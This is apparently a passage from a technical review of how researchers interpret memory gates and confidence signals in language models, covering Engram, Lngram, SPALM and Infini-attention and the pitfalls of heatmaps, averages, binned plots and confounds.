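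Such predictors, often called probes, can also use inputs other than attention. Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Microscope*, trained probes on the ordinary activations of six language models. One set of probes used the hidden state at the first token of the answer. Another used properties of the word distribution decoded from each layer, such as its entropy and the rank of the chosen word. On trivia questions from TriviaQA, the second set correctly classified 73–78 percent of answers as right or wrong.

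For Gemma 2, the probe predicted whether the model was right with 77.4 percent accuracy, compared with 73.5 percent for always guessing the more common outcome. The gain was much larger for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, where the probe reached 77.9 percent and guessing would score 59.1. The most important inputs were the entropy of the final layer and the probability it gave to the chosen word, so the probes partly relearned the model's output confidence. Probes that used only the earlier layers still did better than probes that used only the final one, which suggests that the earlier layers contain additional information about correctness.

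The parametric knowledge score compares the word distributions decoded before and after each feed-forward block, a part of the network associated with stored knowledge. Liu and colleagues designed it this way because they expected answers that draw more on this knowledge to be more reliable. On TriviaQA, probes using the score to predict whether answers were correct had an AUROC of 0.72–0.77. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, probes using the same score reached only 0.54–0.56, barely above chance, even though Liu and colleagues trained new probes for that dataset.

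Liu and colleagues also tested whether internal signals reveal a bad source text. They measured how closely the answer matches the parts of the source the model attended to most, then subtracted a rescaled version of the knowledge score. Averaged over four models, the result was higher on 79 percent of questions for a correct passage than for a copy with the answer replaced. The models' stated confidence favoured the correct passage only about 20 percent of the time. The test compares two versions of the same passage, but a system in use normally has only one and would need a threshold to judge it.

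A successful probe shows that a model contains information about correctness, but the model may not use it. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) tests whether models use their confidence when they can either answer a question or abstain. Calibrated confidence predicted abstention better than the alternatives tested. Shifting the models' confidence by steering, which adds a vector to their activations while they run, also changed how often they abstained.

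Steering could make a model abstain by lowering its confidence or by raising the confidence threshold it requires to answer. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the model's confidence on a question is 0.6. The model would abstain if steering lowered its confidence to 0.4 or raised the threshold to 0.7. The analysis attributed 67 percent of the total effect to changes in confidence and 26 percent to changes in the policy for abstaining. The models also adjusted their abstentions when instructions specified a different threshold.

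This internal signal does much of what a confidence gate is designed to do, although nobody built it as one. But it can control abstention without being accurate. A model that is 95 percent confident in a wrong answer will still give that answer if the threshold for answering is below 95 percent.

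## What do heatmaps and averages of memory gates show?

Most language models that read from a memory learn the memory's gate instead of computing it from a fixed measure. Researchers often explain such a gate with a heatmap, which shades each token by its gate value, or by averaging the gate's values over many tokens, heads or layers. For example, Cheng and colleagues published a heatmap in January 2026 with Engram, their table of short word sequences.

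### How Engram computes its gate

Engram first gives the same identifier to tokens that differ only in details such as capitalisation. This shrinks a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens by 23 percent. At each token, it takes the sequences formed by the last two and the last three identifiers. A table with a row for every possible three-token sequence would be too large, at almost 10¹⁵ rows, so Engram uses a hash function, a fixed arithmetic rule, to convert each sequence into a row number. Unrelated sequences sometimes get the same number. To reduce the effect of these collisions, Engram uses eight hash functions, each with its own table, for each sequence length and joins the 16 resulting rows into one vector.

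The rows retrieved depend only on the last few tokens, so "Princess of Wales" retrieves the same vector in a biography and in the name of a pub. The gate accounts for the wider context by comparing the key made from this vector with the hidden state. Cheng and colleagues intended the gate to suppress a value that doesn't fit the context, for example because two sequences share a row or a word has several meanings.

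Because the network rescales both vectors before comparing them, the gate depends only on the angle $\theta$ between them:

$$\alpha_t = \sigma\!\left(\sqrt{d}\,\cos\theta\right)$$

In the 27-billion-parameter model, $d$ is 2,560 and $\sqrt{d}$ is about 51. The gate is 0.5 when the key and the hidden state are at right angles, 0.9 when the angle between them is 87.5 degrees, and 0.1 when it is 92.5 degrees. The angle between two random vectors of this size is typically within about one degree of a right angle, which gives gates between 0.27 and 0.73. An untrained Engram would therefore also produce an uneven heatmap, so only the position of the high values could be evidence.

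The gate also doesn't control everything the memory adds. After gating, a short convolution combines each token's value with those from 3, 6 and 9 tokens earlier, and the module adds the result to the gated value. The convolution first rescales its inputs to a standard size, so a value gated at 0.05 enters it at almost the same strength as one gated at 0.9. Removing the convolution raised the loss only slightly, so this path probably contributes little.

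### A heatmap of selected gates

In the published heatmap, the gate rises at the last token of names and set phrases, such as "Alexander the Great", "the Milky Way" and "By the way". It does the same in Chinese, for example at the end of the physician Zhang Zhongjing's name. Cheng and colleagues conclude that Engram identifies fixed patterns, so the rest of the network doesn't have to memorise them.

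The model has eight gates per token, one for each of four parallel hidden states, or branches, at each of two layers. In a footnote, Cheng and colleagues write that not every branch has an interpretable pattern, and that the heatmap shows the gate values "most strongly correlated with semantic pattern matching". They therefore chose these gates partly because the gates show the pattern that the heatmap is meant to demonstrate.

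Someone who picked a new gate for each sentence could often find one that peaked at the end of a set phrase by chance. Suppose eight gates vary randomly and independently over a ten-token sentence with one set phrase. Each gate has a 10 percent chance of peaking at the end of the phrase, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57 percent. If the same gate had to peak in the right place in three such sentences, the chance would be only 0.8 percent, even with eight gates to choose from. Cheng and colleagues do not say whether they chose one gate for all samples or chose separately for each.

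The heatmap is still reasonable evidence that some Engram gates respond to the ends of phrases, especially if one gate does so in both languages. Chen and colleagues summarise it as gates opening for names and fixed phrases, which is right for the gates shown. But the heatmap gives no information about the other gates. If the displayed gate is 0.9 at "Great" and the other seven are 0.1, the average of all eight is 0.2. A low gate also doesn't mean that Engram skipped the lookup, since it reads its table at every token.

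The heatmap provides even less evidence about confidence. As with routers, the model is already predicting the next word when it processes "Great", so a high gate there can't show that it was sure of "Great". One of the two modules is also at layer 2 of 30. Cheng and colleagues found this early position best for a single module, although they note that the hidden state there has gathered less context for the gate to use. A gate at that depth may reflect how well a phrase fits the preceding text, but the model has not yet done most of the computation that determines its final prediction.

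### The same phrases in Lngram

*Lngram* (Zheng, Xia and colleagues, 2026) includes a similar figure for a memory that is addressed differently. Lngram converts parts of the hidden state into symbols, each with 16 possible values, and looks up sequences of two or three symbols. Every sequence has its own row, so there are no collisions. Lngram uses the same gate formula as Engram, with a separate gate for each sequence length.

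The figure shows the gate for three-symbol sequences at one early layer, on two phrases that also appear in Engram's heatmap. The gate peaks at "Great" in "Alexander the Great" and at "Wales" in "The Princess of Wales". Finding the pattern in a second design makes it less likely that Engram's pattern was due to which examples happened to be selected, though two familiar phrases and one gate are a small sample.

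The peaks are only 0.0853 and 0.0766. In this formula, any gate below 0.5 means that the key and the hidden state point slightly away from each other. This is true even at the peaks, so the figure shows only that they point away from each other less at the end of a phrase than elsewhere. Zheng and colleagues describe the gate as a continuous adjustment instead of an on-off switch, which fits these numbers better than saying that the model retrieves the phrase at the peaks.

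Gate values also don't show that Lngram relies less on its memory than DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, where gates reached 0.26, because the two models' value vectors may differ in length. The meaning of a weight also depends on the readout. *Lngram v2* (2026) offers a readout in which retrieved entries compete for a fixed total weight, with an optional empty entry that takes some of the weight and adds nothing to the output. An entry's weight can then fall only because another entry's score rose.

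### What happens without the whole memory

Cheng and colleagues also set Engram's output to zero at every token while the trained model answered test questions. On tests of factual knowledge, the model kept between 29 percent (on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions) and 44 percent of its original performance. On reading comprehension, where the answer is in the supplied text, it kept between 81 percent and 93 percent (on C3, a Chinese reading test).

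Part of this contrast may come from the test formats. TriviaQA requires the model to write the answer, while C3 is multiple choice, so a model would keep some of its C3 score by guessing. Still, losing more than half its score on every factual test is strong evidence that the trained model depends on the module.

The 27-billion-parameter Engram model scored 50.7 on TriviaQA, and about 15, or 29 percent of that, after the ablation. A model of the same size trained without Engram scored 48.8, so the large drop doesn't show that the model needed a memory to learn those facts. The drop reflects where this model came to store its knowledge, though some of it may also come from the unfamiliar state that the ablation creates.

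The test also doesn't support reading the gate token by token, because it removed the memory everywhere, whether the gate was high or low. A model that depends on lookups at the ends of names, where its gates are high, and a model that depends equally on lookups at every token could both lose 71 percent of their TriviaQA score. The damage could also appear far from the lookup, because the hidden states of later tokens depend on those of earlier ones. With Engram, the hidden states at layer 5 most resemble those at about layer 12 of the model without it, so removing the memory gives many later layers quite different input.

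In a separate experiment, Cheng and colleagues trained versions of a smaller model with different parts missing. Removing the context-dependent gate was among the three changes that raised the loss most, which is evidence that the gate's variation matters. The result may not carry over to other kinds of data. In *Does Engram Do Memory Retrieval in Autoregressive Image Generation?* (2026), an image generator did at least as well with a constant gate of 0.10 or 0.25 as with its learned one, so a heatmap of the learned gate might show patterns that contribute nothing to the images.

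### Averages close to zero

Averages avoid the problem of choosing examples, and they can be informative when extreme. *Think Twice* (2026), a technical report on the Metis-1.6 models, describes two language models with an Engram-style memory. After training, the average gate value at each point where the memory entered the network was between 0.0001 and 0.0031. The report concludes that removing the memory would do almost no harm.

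A small gate alone would not justify this, because a long value vector could compensate for it. The report therefore also measures the size of the memory's addition relative to the hidden state, $\lVert\Delta\rVert / \lVert h\rVert$, which accounts for both the gate and the length of the vector. More papers could easily include this ratio.

*Think Twice* offers two explanations for the closed gates. The layers before the memory already combine neighbouring tokens, so they may do the same job. And with about 1.73 million rows per table and 805 billion training tokens, many sequences share rows, which makes the retrieved vectors noisy. A third possible explanation is that the gates closed early in training, while the table was still mostly noise. They would then have passed little error signal back to the table, giving its rows less chance to become useful. The averages show that these models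 ended up making little use of the memory, but they don't rule out that it could have helped.

### SPALM's histograms

An average or histogram over a whole dataset can also hide where the memory is used. SPALM, the 2021 model of Yogatama and colleagues, retrieves up to four tokens that followed similar passages in its training text and combines them into a vector $m_t$. It then mixes this vector with the hidden state:

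$$z_t = (1-g_t)\odot m_t + g_t \odot h_t$$

The symbol $\odot$ means that each of the 512 entries has its own gate value, and here a *low* value puts more weight on the memory.

Yogatama and colleagues plotted histograms of the gate values for two datasets. The values cluster around 1 on enwik8, where the model predicts Wikipedia text one character at a time. They are less concentrated around 1 on news articles from the WMT collection, where the model predicts words or parts of words. The researchers inferred that the model uses its memory more on news.

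SPALM's long-term memory also improved prediction more on news, where it got more weight, than on enwik8. On news, SPALM's perplexity was 14.0, compared with 15.5 for a similar model without the long-term memory, a gain of about 0.15 bits per token. On enwik8, the gain was 0.01 bits per character, or about 0.05 bits for a five-character word.

The gate gave less weight to the memory on enwik8 than on news, even though the memory was right more often on enwik8. The nearest stored example supplied the correct next token 70 percent of the time on enwik8 and 44 percent of the time on news. The gate probably gave the memory less weight on enwik8 because the next character is often easy to predict from the local text as well. This counts against treating the weight on a memory as the chance that the memory is correct.

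The histograms also combine all tokens and all 512 entries, so the same histogram could come from a model that always reserves half its entries for the memory or from one that switches every entry to the memory on half the tokens. Only the second model's gates would show which tokens need the memory.

Yogatama and colleagues' heatmaps show both vertical and horizontal stripes. The vertical stripes, on news, are some gate entries that give the memory more weight at almost every token. On enwik8, many entries shift weight to the memory together as the model spells out "Egypt", which produces horizontal stripes. But the heatmaps show only a small subset of the 512 entries on short passages, and the researchers caution against using them to draw conclusions about how the model works.

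### One gate per attention head

When a gate stays constant after training, researchers often read its value as a summary of how much a head or layer uses the memory. Infini-attention (Munkhdalai et al., 2024) has one such gate, $\sigma(\beta)$, per attention head. It splits long text into segments and compresses the earlier ones into a fixed-size memory.

In a heatmap of all the heads, Munkhdalai and colleagues identified "specialized" heads with gates near 0 or 1 and "mixer" heads with gates near 0.5. They interpreted the mixers as combining recent text with long-term memory. But if $\beta$ starts at 0, every gate starts at 0.5, and a head that learned nothing about the memory would look like a mixer. The specialized heads are harder to explain this way, because if their gates started at 0.5, training must have moved them a long way. The learning rate of 0.01 in the small models allowed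 that.

Hugging Face's *A failed experiment* (2024) shows that gates can stay near their starting value during training. Engineers at the company added Infini-attention to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and tested whether the model could repeat a passkey, a number hidden in long irrelevant text. The model failed when the passkey was in an earlier segment, and about 95 percent of its gates were still close to the starting value of 0.5.

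The engineers started every $\beta$ at 0. Their optimiser, Adam, rescales gradients so that each step changes $\beta$ by at most roughly the learning rate. They calculated that $\beta$ could have moved by only 0.03 over the whole run, which keeps the gate between 0.4925 and 0.5075. They give a narrower range of 0.4992 to 0.5008, but that corresponds to a movement of 0.003. Reaching a gate of 0.98 requires a $\beta$ of about 4. This would take more than 13,000 steps in the same direction at Llama 3's usual learning rate of 0.0003, or 400 steps at 0.01.

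Hugging Face then changed the training twice:

| Training | Gates | Passkey in an earlier segment |
|---|---|---|
| Original settings | About 95% near 0.5 | Failed |
| Learning rate of 0.01 for the gates | About 95% from 0.4 to 0.5, none above 0.6 | Failed |
| Also no weight decay, and 16 segments per text | Spread from 0 to 1, with 10% above 0.9 | Succeeded in some examples |

Weight decay pulls learned parameters toward 0, which pulls these gates toward 0.5. The engineers removed it and increased the number of segments at the same time, so the experiment doesn't show which change let the gates move away from 0.5. The final gates resembled the published ones, but retrieval was still unreliable, and the engineers abandoned the method. A wide spread of gate values therefore doesn't guarantee that a memory works well.

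The second model relied on its memory, although its gates and retrieval results could suggest otherwise. Its gates were unremarkable and it never retrieved a passkey from the earlier segment, but it produced nonsense when the engineers removed the memory.

In *Probing the Limits of Compressive Memory*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a 300-million-parameter model with the same design. Its average gate, which they call the balance factor, settled at about 0.30, and they describe this as roughly 30 percent weight on memory. But only two of the 96 heads have a gate that rounds to 0.3. The gates are between 0.6 and 0.9 in the first three layers and all about 0.1 in the last five.

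Huang and colleagues conclude that the early layers handle long-range context. However, half of their training texts had 418 tokens or fewer and a segment had 1,024, so most texts had no earlier segment to store in memory. If an empty memory returns zeros, a gate of 0.9 on such a text only shrinks ordinary attention to a tenth of its size. The early heads may therefore have learned to reduce ordinary attention rather than to use the memory.

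The learning rate also raises doubt about whether training produced the difference between early and late layers. It peaked at 0.00006 and then declined over 30,000 steps, so Adam could have moved each underlying number by about 1 at most. Huang and colleagues use a hard sigmoid, a version of the sigmoid made of straight lines. In its usual form, a change of 1 moves the gate by only 0.17. With that function and learning rate, gates of 0.1 and 0.9 could not both have come from the same starting value. Either the gates had a higher learning rate or a steeper function, or the layers started at different values. If the layers started at different values, the difference between them could largely be a product of the set-up.

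After further training on passkey retrieval, the model with memory retrieved a passkey from the very beginning of a 16,384-token text 45 percent of the time, compared with 14 percent for a model without the memory. This is evidence that the memory can help, but it doesn't show that the heads with the highest gates were responsible.

### A "direct readout" for each layer

In three training runs, Borazjanizadeh and McClelland found the opposite pattern across layers, with larger gates in deeper layers. Their model reads one sentence at a time and keeps the last 40 in memory, each as a single vector. Six of its twelve layers read from this memory, each through its own gate. During these runs, the gates rose quickly at first and then more slowly.

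They call the gate a "direct readout" of the weight on memory because it scales the memory's contribution and does not change ordinary attention. But each layer also has its own learned matrices for the retrieved vectors, and these can make the contribution larger or smaller even when the gate value is the same. The hidden state may also grow as layers add to it. If it is four times as long at layer 12 as at layer 2, the memory's contribution must also be four times as large to have the same relative effect. Comparing the size of each contribution with the size of the hidden state, as *Think Twice* does, would help show whether the deeper layers really use the memory more.

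If the gates all started at the same value, training produced their ordering across layers. Their rise over time is harder to interpret. Borazjanizadeh and McClelland suggest that the model increases the gates as its sentence vectors become more informative. But during the same period, they gradually began to blank out 15 percent of the words in the current sentence to encourage use of the memory. They also lengthened the training passages in stages, which gave the model more earlier sentences to read. Either change could have raised the gates, which keep their values after training even though the blanking stops.

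As support, they cite a version in which later prediction errors could not influence how the model wrote earlier sentence vectors. Its perplexity was 35.0, against 29.8 for the original. This shows that training the contents of the memory matters, but it doesn't test whether a layer with a larger gate depends on them more. The model can also use its memory without a memory gate, because it begins each sentence with the stored vector of the previous one, which ordinary attention can read. Replacing that vector with a fixed start marker raised perplexity from 29.8 to 30.2, so even a gate of zero in all six layers would not mean that the model ignored its memory.

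## What does sorting tokens by gate value show?

Binned analysis covers more text than a heatmap of a few chosen sentences and keeps more detail than a single average for a whole dataset. A researcher runs a trained model over a large sample of text, records the gate value and the loss at every token, sorts the tokens into bins by gate value, and calculates the average loss in each bin. If high gate values indicated good predictions, the average loss would fall from the lowest bin to the highest. The same method works with the entropy of the output in place of the loss, but the two can disagree because a model that is confidently wrong has low entropy and a high loss.

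Economists call a plot of such averages a binscatter. Cattaneo, Crump and colleagues (2019), in *On Binscatter*, point out that it shows only the average of one quantity at each level of the other. They simulated four datasets with very different amounts of scatter and got identical binned plots. An average loss of 4 could come from a bin where every token has a loss near 4, or from one where half the tokens are near 0 and half near 8, in which case the gate value predicts a single token's loss poorly.

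### Five bins from a small Engram model

Soon after Engram appeared, Lin tested whether collisions between word sequences in its tables do any harm (*A Collision-Free Hot-Tier Extension for Engram-Style Conditional Memory*, January 2026). Lin built a variant, Engram-Nine, that gives each of the most frequent sequences its own row. With the same total number of parameters, Engram-Nine's loss was 4.480, compared with 4.481 for ordinary Engram. Lin then sorted the tokens by gate value to find out why removing collisions had not helped.

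The models were small. The main network had 185 million parameters, and the memory tables had another 128 million. Training used about 82 million tokens of educational web pages. A loss of 4.48 corresponds to a perplexity of 88, far worse than current models achieve. Lin describes the study as a quick test of an idea and warns that larger models may behave differently.

The bins below come from an ordinary Engram model. "Frequent" sequences are those among the 100,000 most common in the training text.

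| Gate | Share of all tokens | Share of frequent sequences | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 11% | 27.3% | 3.94 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 18% | 34.1% | 3.90 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 16% | 47.7% | 3.94 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 25% | 67.2% | 4.63 |
| Above 0.8 | 30% | 76.2% | 5.28 |

Loss is flat for gates below 0.6 and then rises steeply. It is 1.38 higher in the top bin than in the second, so the model typically gave the correct next token about four times as much probability in the second bin. A high gate in this model was therefore a sign of a worse prediction. Gates also tended to be higher for frequent sequences, although Chen and colleagues later found the opposite in much larger models.

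### An early preference that persists?

Lin had expected gates to open where predictions are good, and calls the result a mismatch. The proposed explanation is that the gate learns early in training to open more for frequent sequences, because they are easier to predict at first. Later the loss on rare sequences drops below the loss on frequent ones, but by then the gating pattern is fixed.

The training records partly support this explanation. In one Engram-Nine version, frequent sequences had lower loss than rare ones until about step 2,500 of 5,000, and higher loss afterwards. Their average gate value stayed higher throughout, and the same happened in all three training runs.

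But the difference between the two average gates shrank steadily and was still shrinking when the recording ended. Lin notes this and suggests that longer training might have corrected the gate. The learning rate may also have limited how far the gates adjusted, because it declined along a cosine curve to a tenth of its peak. On the usual form of that curve, it would have been at about 42 percent of the peak at step 3,000 and 12 percent at step 4,500, so the whole network would have adjusted more slowly by then.

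The difference between frequent and rare sequences is also too small to explain the differences in loss between bins. In the model that produced the table, frequent sequences had an average loss only 0.07 higher than rare ones. The share of frequent sequences rises by 42 percentage points from the second bin to the top one. If loss depended only on whether a sequence was frequent, that would raise the average loss by 0.42 × 0.07 = 0.03, but the actual rise is 1.38. The share of frequent sequences also rises by 20 points from the first bin to the third, yet the loss is 3.94 in both.

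So the loss must rise with the gate among the frequent sequences, among the rare ones, or both. Frequency could still be involved, because a two-way split is crude. "Of the" and "in order" are both very common, but thousands of words can follow "of the", while "to" nearly always follows "in order". If the gate is higher after "of the", the loss would rise steeply across the gate bins, and splitting sequences into frequent and rare wouldn't reveal why.

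Lin kept only the final state of the model in the five-bin table, so the history of its gates is unknown. The training history above comes from a different model, an Engram-Nine model, so using it to explain the table is reasonable only if the two models developed alike.

Each version has gates at layers 2, 4 and 6, all reading the same tables. At layer 2, the gates favoured frequent sequences in every version. At layer 6, they favoured rare sequences in all the Engram-Nine versions, by about 0.06, and slightly in the ordinary version with the largest tables. The other ordinary versions still favoured frequent sequences at layer 6. Lin suggests that hidden states in deeper layers represent more abstract information, which fits a memory of short word sequences less well. Because a token has only one loss, shared by all three layers, an explanation based on which tokens had the lower loss early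 in training doesn't by itself predict opposite preferences at layers 2 and 6.

A more basic problem is that training raises a gate's value where more of the memory vector would reduce the loss, whether the token is easy or hard. A gate that opens mostly on hard tokens may therefore be working as trained.

Lin also observed that average gate values fell from nearly 1.0 early in training to between 0.6 and 0.7, and interpreted this as declining trust in the memory. But if the memory vectors grew longer over the same period, a gate of 0.65 might add more to the hidden state than a gate of 1.0 did earlier.

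Lin proposes two ways to test the idea of a persistent preference, but did not run either experiment. One is to reset the gate's key matrix at intervals during training, and the other is to give frequent and rare sequences separate matrices. Either change should weaken the mismatch if an early preference causes it.

### High loss does not mean that the memory hurts

The five bins show how well the model predicted tokens with its memory, but not how well it would have predicted the same tokens without that memory. In the next table, the losses with memory are Lin's, and the losses without memory are invented.

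| Gate | Loss with memory | Without memory, case A | Without memory, case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2–0.4 | 3.90 | 3.95 | 4.10 |
| 0.8–1.0 | 5.28 | 5.90 | 5.10 |

In case A, the memory lowers the loss by 0.05 where the gate is low and by 0.62 where it is high, so the gate is high where the memory is most useful. In case B, the memory lowers the loss by 0.20 where the gate is low and raises it by 0.18 where the gate is high. Lin's results fit both cases equally well. Similarly, a doctor's sickest patients may have the worst outcomes even if the treatment helps them most.

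A researcher can easily fill in the missing column by running the trained model on the same tokens with the memory's output set to zero. However, this puts the model in an unfamiliar state, which may make the memory look more useful than it is. Training a second model without a memory avoids that problem, but that model will have learned to store some of the same information elsewhere.

Bi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Is Not Always Needed*, compared language models with and without Engram-style memories on biology and chemistry questions. Adding a memory to Qwen2.5-7B raised its accuracy on questions about laboratory protocols from 0.46 to 0.53. On a test of understanding molecules, accuracy fell from 0.63 to 0.56, though that drop is not much larger than the variation between repeated runs. The memory fixed some failures and caused others, which an average loss measured only with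 the memory switched on could not have revealed.

The comparison can also be made token by token. In *From Lookups to Lessons*, a memory changed the model's top token at 19,254 of 463,520 steps, or 4.2 percent. A separate gate, fitted on labelled questions to keep the helpful changes and block the harmful ones, accepted 10,614 changes and blocked 8,640. Compared with always using the memory at a fixed strength, the gate made no clear difference to accuracy. The share of exactly correct answers changed by 0.07 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from −0.06 to 0.19. At the other 95.8 percent of steps, the top token was the same with or without the memory, so these steps would dominate an average over all the tokens in a bin.

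Sorting tokens by gate value and comparing the memory's benefit in each bin is better than comparing the loss, but token difficulty can still confound the result. Loss cannot fall below zero, so a memory can reduce a loss of 0.1 by at most 0.1, while it can reduce a loss of 6 by much more. If the gate is high on hard tokens for some unrelated reason, the benefit may rise with the gate anyway. The comparison should therefore use tokens that were about equally hard without the memory.

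### Properties of the text that affect both

Word frequency is the most obvious confound. The last few tokens determine the key used to compute Engram's gate, and they also affect how predictable the next token is. Frequent sequences often end in function words, which many different words can follow. Rare sequences often end partway through a name or a long word, where the next token may be almost certain. Gate values could therefore correlate with high loss merely because the gate responds to the kind of sequence it has just received.

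Differences associated with frequency can also look more meaningful than they are. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) gave five small language models a copying task with words from four frequency bands. For each band, they searched for a circuit, a set of connections in the network that suffices for the task. The circuits differed, and those for rare words were larger. Yet connections found with one band also helped with the others, and in all but the smallest model, a core shared by most bands recovered at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance. They call this "phantom specialization". They also built a task on which models used different components for two rules, and the same tests detected that difference. They studied circuits, not gates, but a gate that differs between rare and common words needs a similar check before anyone concludes that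 the model processes them differently.

Part of speech is closely related to frequency, and it explained far more of the variation in the copy switch on CNN/DailyMail than entropy did. Punctuation can distort a binned plot much as it can distort a correlation. The token after a full stop is usually hard to predict, so a gate that is high at full stops would raise the top bin's average loss even if it were unrelated to loss at other tokens.

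The first tokens of a passage tend to have high loss because they have little context. Within a word, the first piece is usually harder to predict than the rest. In *From Lookups to Lessons*, 7,493 of the 10,614 changes that the gate accepted (71 percent) were at the first token of an answer, so comparing steps with accepted changes to all other steps would largely mean comparing first tokens with later ones.

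Mixing different kinds of text can create a pattern that exists in none of them. Suppose gates average 0.3 on web pages and 0.7 on computer code, and loss averages 3.0 on web pages and 1.5 on code. The low bins will then contain mostly web pages and the high bins mostly code. The combined plot will show loss falling by about half as the gate rises, even if gate and loss are unrelated within each kind of text. Someone could easily mistake this for evidence that the memory makes the model more confident.

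### Comparing like with like

The simplest control is to compare tokens with high and low gate values only when they have the same value of the suspected confound. In this invented example, loss depends only on how frequent a sequence is, and the gate is usually high on frequent sequences.

| Sequence | Tokens with a low gate | Tokens with a high gate | Average loss, low or high gate |
|---|---|---|---|
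| Frequent | 100 | 900 | 5.0 |
| Rare | 900 | 100 | 3.0 |

Without the control, the average loss is 3.2 for low gates and 4.8 for high ones. Within each row, the two averages are equal. For a continuous property such as frequency, researchers can pair each high-gate token with a low-gate token of similar frequency and discard tokens without a close enough match. The largest difference they allow within a pair is called a caliper. A tighter caliper makes the pairs more alike but excludes more tokens, and those that remain may no longer be typical of the text.

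Shuffling the gate values is another way to test this. If a researcher shuffles them among all 2,000 tokens in this example, the gap between high and low gates disappears, apart from chance variation. This shows only that the original gap of 1.6 was not due to chance. If the researcher instead shuffles the gates separately among the frequent tokens and among the rare ones, the gap stays at 1.6. The gates are now assigned to different tokens but still reflect how frequent the sequences are, so frequency must account for the whole pattern. If the gates carried information beyond frequency, the second shuffle would weaken their association with loss.

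The strictest comparison is between occurrences of the same word or sequence. In the second memory layer of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, Chen and colleagues measured gate energy (the sum of the squared gates at a token) for "a good" in different sentences. It was 0.0456 in "key to a good holiday" and 0.0008 in "there is a good and clear reason". The first is 57 times the second, which corresponds to a gate about 7.5 times as large. Neither the frequency of "a good" nor its part of speech can explain the difference. If the loss at the next token also differed systematically between high-gate and low-gate occurrences of "a good", that would be much better evidence than the five bins.

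However, this kind of comparison leaves out most of the data. On English text outside the model's training data, the identity of the table row explained 92 percent of the variance in log gate energy at the first memory layer and 67 percent at the second. A comparison within one sequence can use only the remaining 8 or 33 percent of that variance. It also needs sequences that occur many times, and rows with at least 20 lookups accounted for only 9 percent of all lookups. The results would provide little evidence about rare names, for which people most often want to know whether a model is relying on its memory.

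### Partial correlation and regression

When there are too few tokens for matching, a researcher can remove the influence of a confound mathematically. The partial correlation between two quantities is the correlation that remains after subtracting what a third quantity predicts about each. With $g$ for the gate, $e$ for entropy and $f$ for frequency, it is

$$r_{ge\cdot f} = \frac{r_{ge} - r_{gf}\,r_{ef}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{gf}^2)(1-r_{ef}^2)}}$$

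Suppose the gate has a correlation of −0.40 with entropy, so that high gates appear to go with confident predictions. Suppose also that frequency has a correlation of 0.6 with the gate and −0.6 with entropy. Frequency alone would then produce a correlation of 0.6 × (−0.6) = −0.36. The partial correlation is

$$\frac{-0.40 - (-0.36)}{\sqrt{0.64 \times 0.64}} = \frac{-0.04}{0.64} \approx -0.06$$

The control removes almost all of the original correlation. A control can also reveal a relationship. If the original correlation had been 0 and the other two correlations had stayed the same, the partial correlation would have been 0.36/0.64 = 0.56. A flat binned plot therefore doesn't prove that a gate is uninformative.

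The correction depends on measuring the confound accurately. If the researcher's word counts correlate at only 0.8 with the frequency that matters, the two correlations with frequency would shrink to 0.48 and −0.48. The partial correlation would then be −0.22, and the gate would seem to carry information that it doesn't have. This is a risk in practice. Chen and colleagues counted sequences in 115 million tokens of mostly English text. For the two-token tables in the first memory layer, about 4 percent of lookups on new English text read rows that never came up in the count. For Chinese text the figure was 43 percent, and all those lookups would have the same recorded frequency of zero.

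Ordinary correlation also assumes a straight-line relationship, so researchers often correlate ranks instead of raw values. Any steadily rising curve then counts as a perfect correlation. In *What Does a Token Cost?*, Du, Han and colleagues (2026) used ranks to test whether different families of models found the same tokens difficult, measuring difficulty by how large a model has to be to reproduce each token of a text. Some agreement is inevitable because surprising tokens are hard for every model. After controlling for position and for how surprising each token was, they still found partial rank correlations of 0.32 to 0.48 between families. Further controls changed these by less than 0.05, which makes a hidden confound less likely but can't rule out one that nobody measured.

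Du and colleagues took one of their measures of surprise from a separate model. The same precaution makes sense when studying gates, because a model's own output entropy depends partly on its memory gate, and controlling for that entropy may remove part of the effect under study.

Nested regression extends the idea to many properties at once. The researcher fits a formula that predicts the loss or entropy from frequency, part of speech, position and type of text, then adds the gate and measures how much the prediction improves, preferably on text not used for fitting. With the correlations above, the gate alone explains 16 percent of the variance in entropy and frequency alone explains 36 percent. Together they explain 36.25 percent, so the gate adds 0.25 percentage points.

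The total is more trustworthy than the share the formula assigns to each property. In a regression in *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally* (2025), word frequency and word length had a correlation of −0.7, and leaving out length made the coefficient for frequency significantly negative. Adding or dropping a correlated property can change a coefficient for a gate in the same way, so a paper should report the result with several sets of controls.

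Researchers who want both controls and a binned plot face a further trap. A common method is to subtract what the controls predict from both quantities and then sort the leftovers into bins. Cattaneo and colleagues show that this can produce a badly wrong curve if the true relationship is not a straight line and the controls are correlated with the quantity on the horizontal axis. Lin's data appear to have both features, since the loss is flat before it rises and the gate is related to frequency. The remedy is to estimate the bins and the controls together:

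$$y_i = \mu(x_i) + \gamma_1 w_{i1} + \gamma_2 w_{i2} + \dots + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $y_i$ is the loss at token $i$, $\mu(x_i)$ is a separate constant for each gate bin, the $w$ terms are properties such as frequency and position, and $\varepsilon_i$ is the remaining error. The plot shows the $\mu(x_i)$ constants. In the 2024 version of their paper, Cattaneo and colleagues applied their methods to two earlier studies and got results that differed substantially from the original ones.

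### Bin edges, counts and dependent tokens

A binned plot also depends on where the bin edges are. Lin's second and top bins differ by 1.38 in average loss. Merging the same tokens from five bins into two, split at a gate of 0.6, gives average losses of 3.92 and 4.98, a gap of 1.06. Splitting at 0.4 gives a gap of 0.83.

Bins of equal width can also be almost empty. Lin's bins hold enough tokens, with 30 percent in the top bin and 11 percent in the lowest. But in *Think Twice*, the average memory gate was at most 0.0141 even after post-training, so at least 93 percent of tokens must have gates below 0.2 and would fall into Lin's lowest bin. In the question that Chen and colleagues traced, which was about a novel, every token would fall into the lowest two bins. A few unusual tokens would determine the averages in the other bins.

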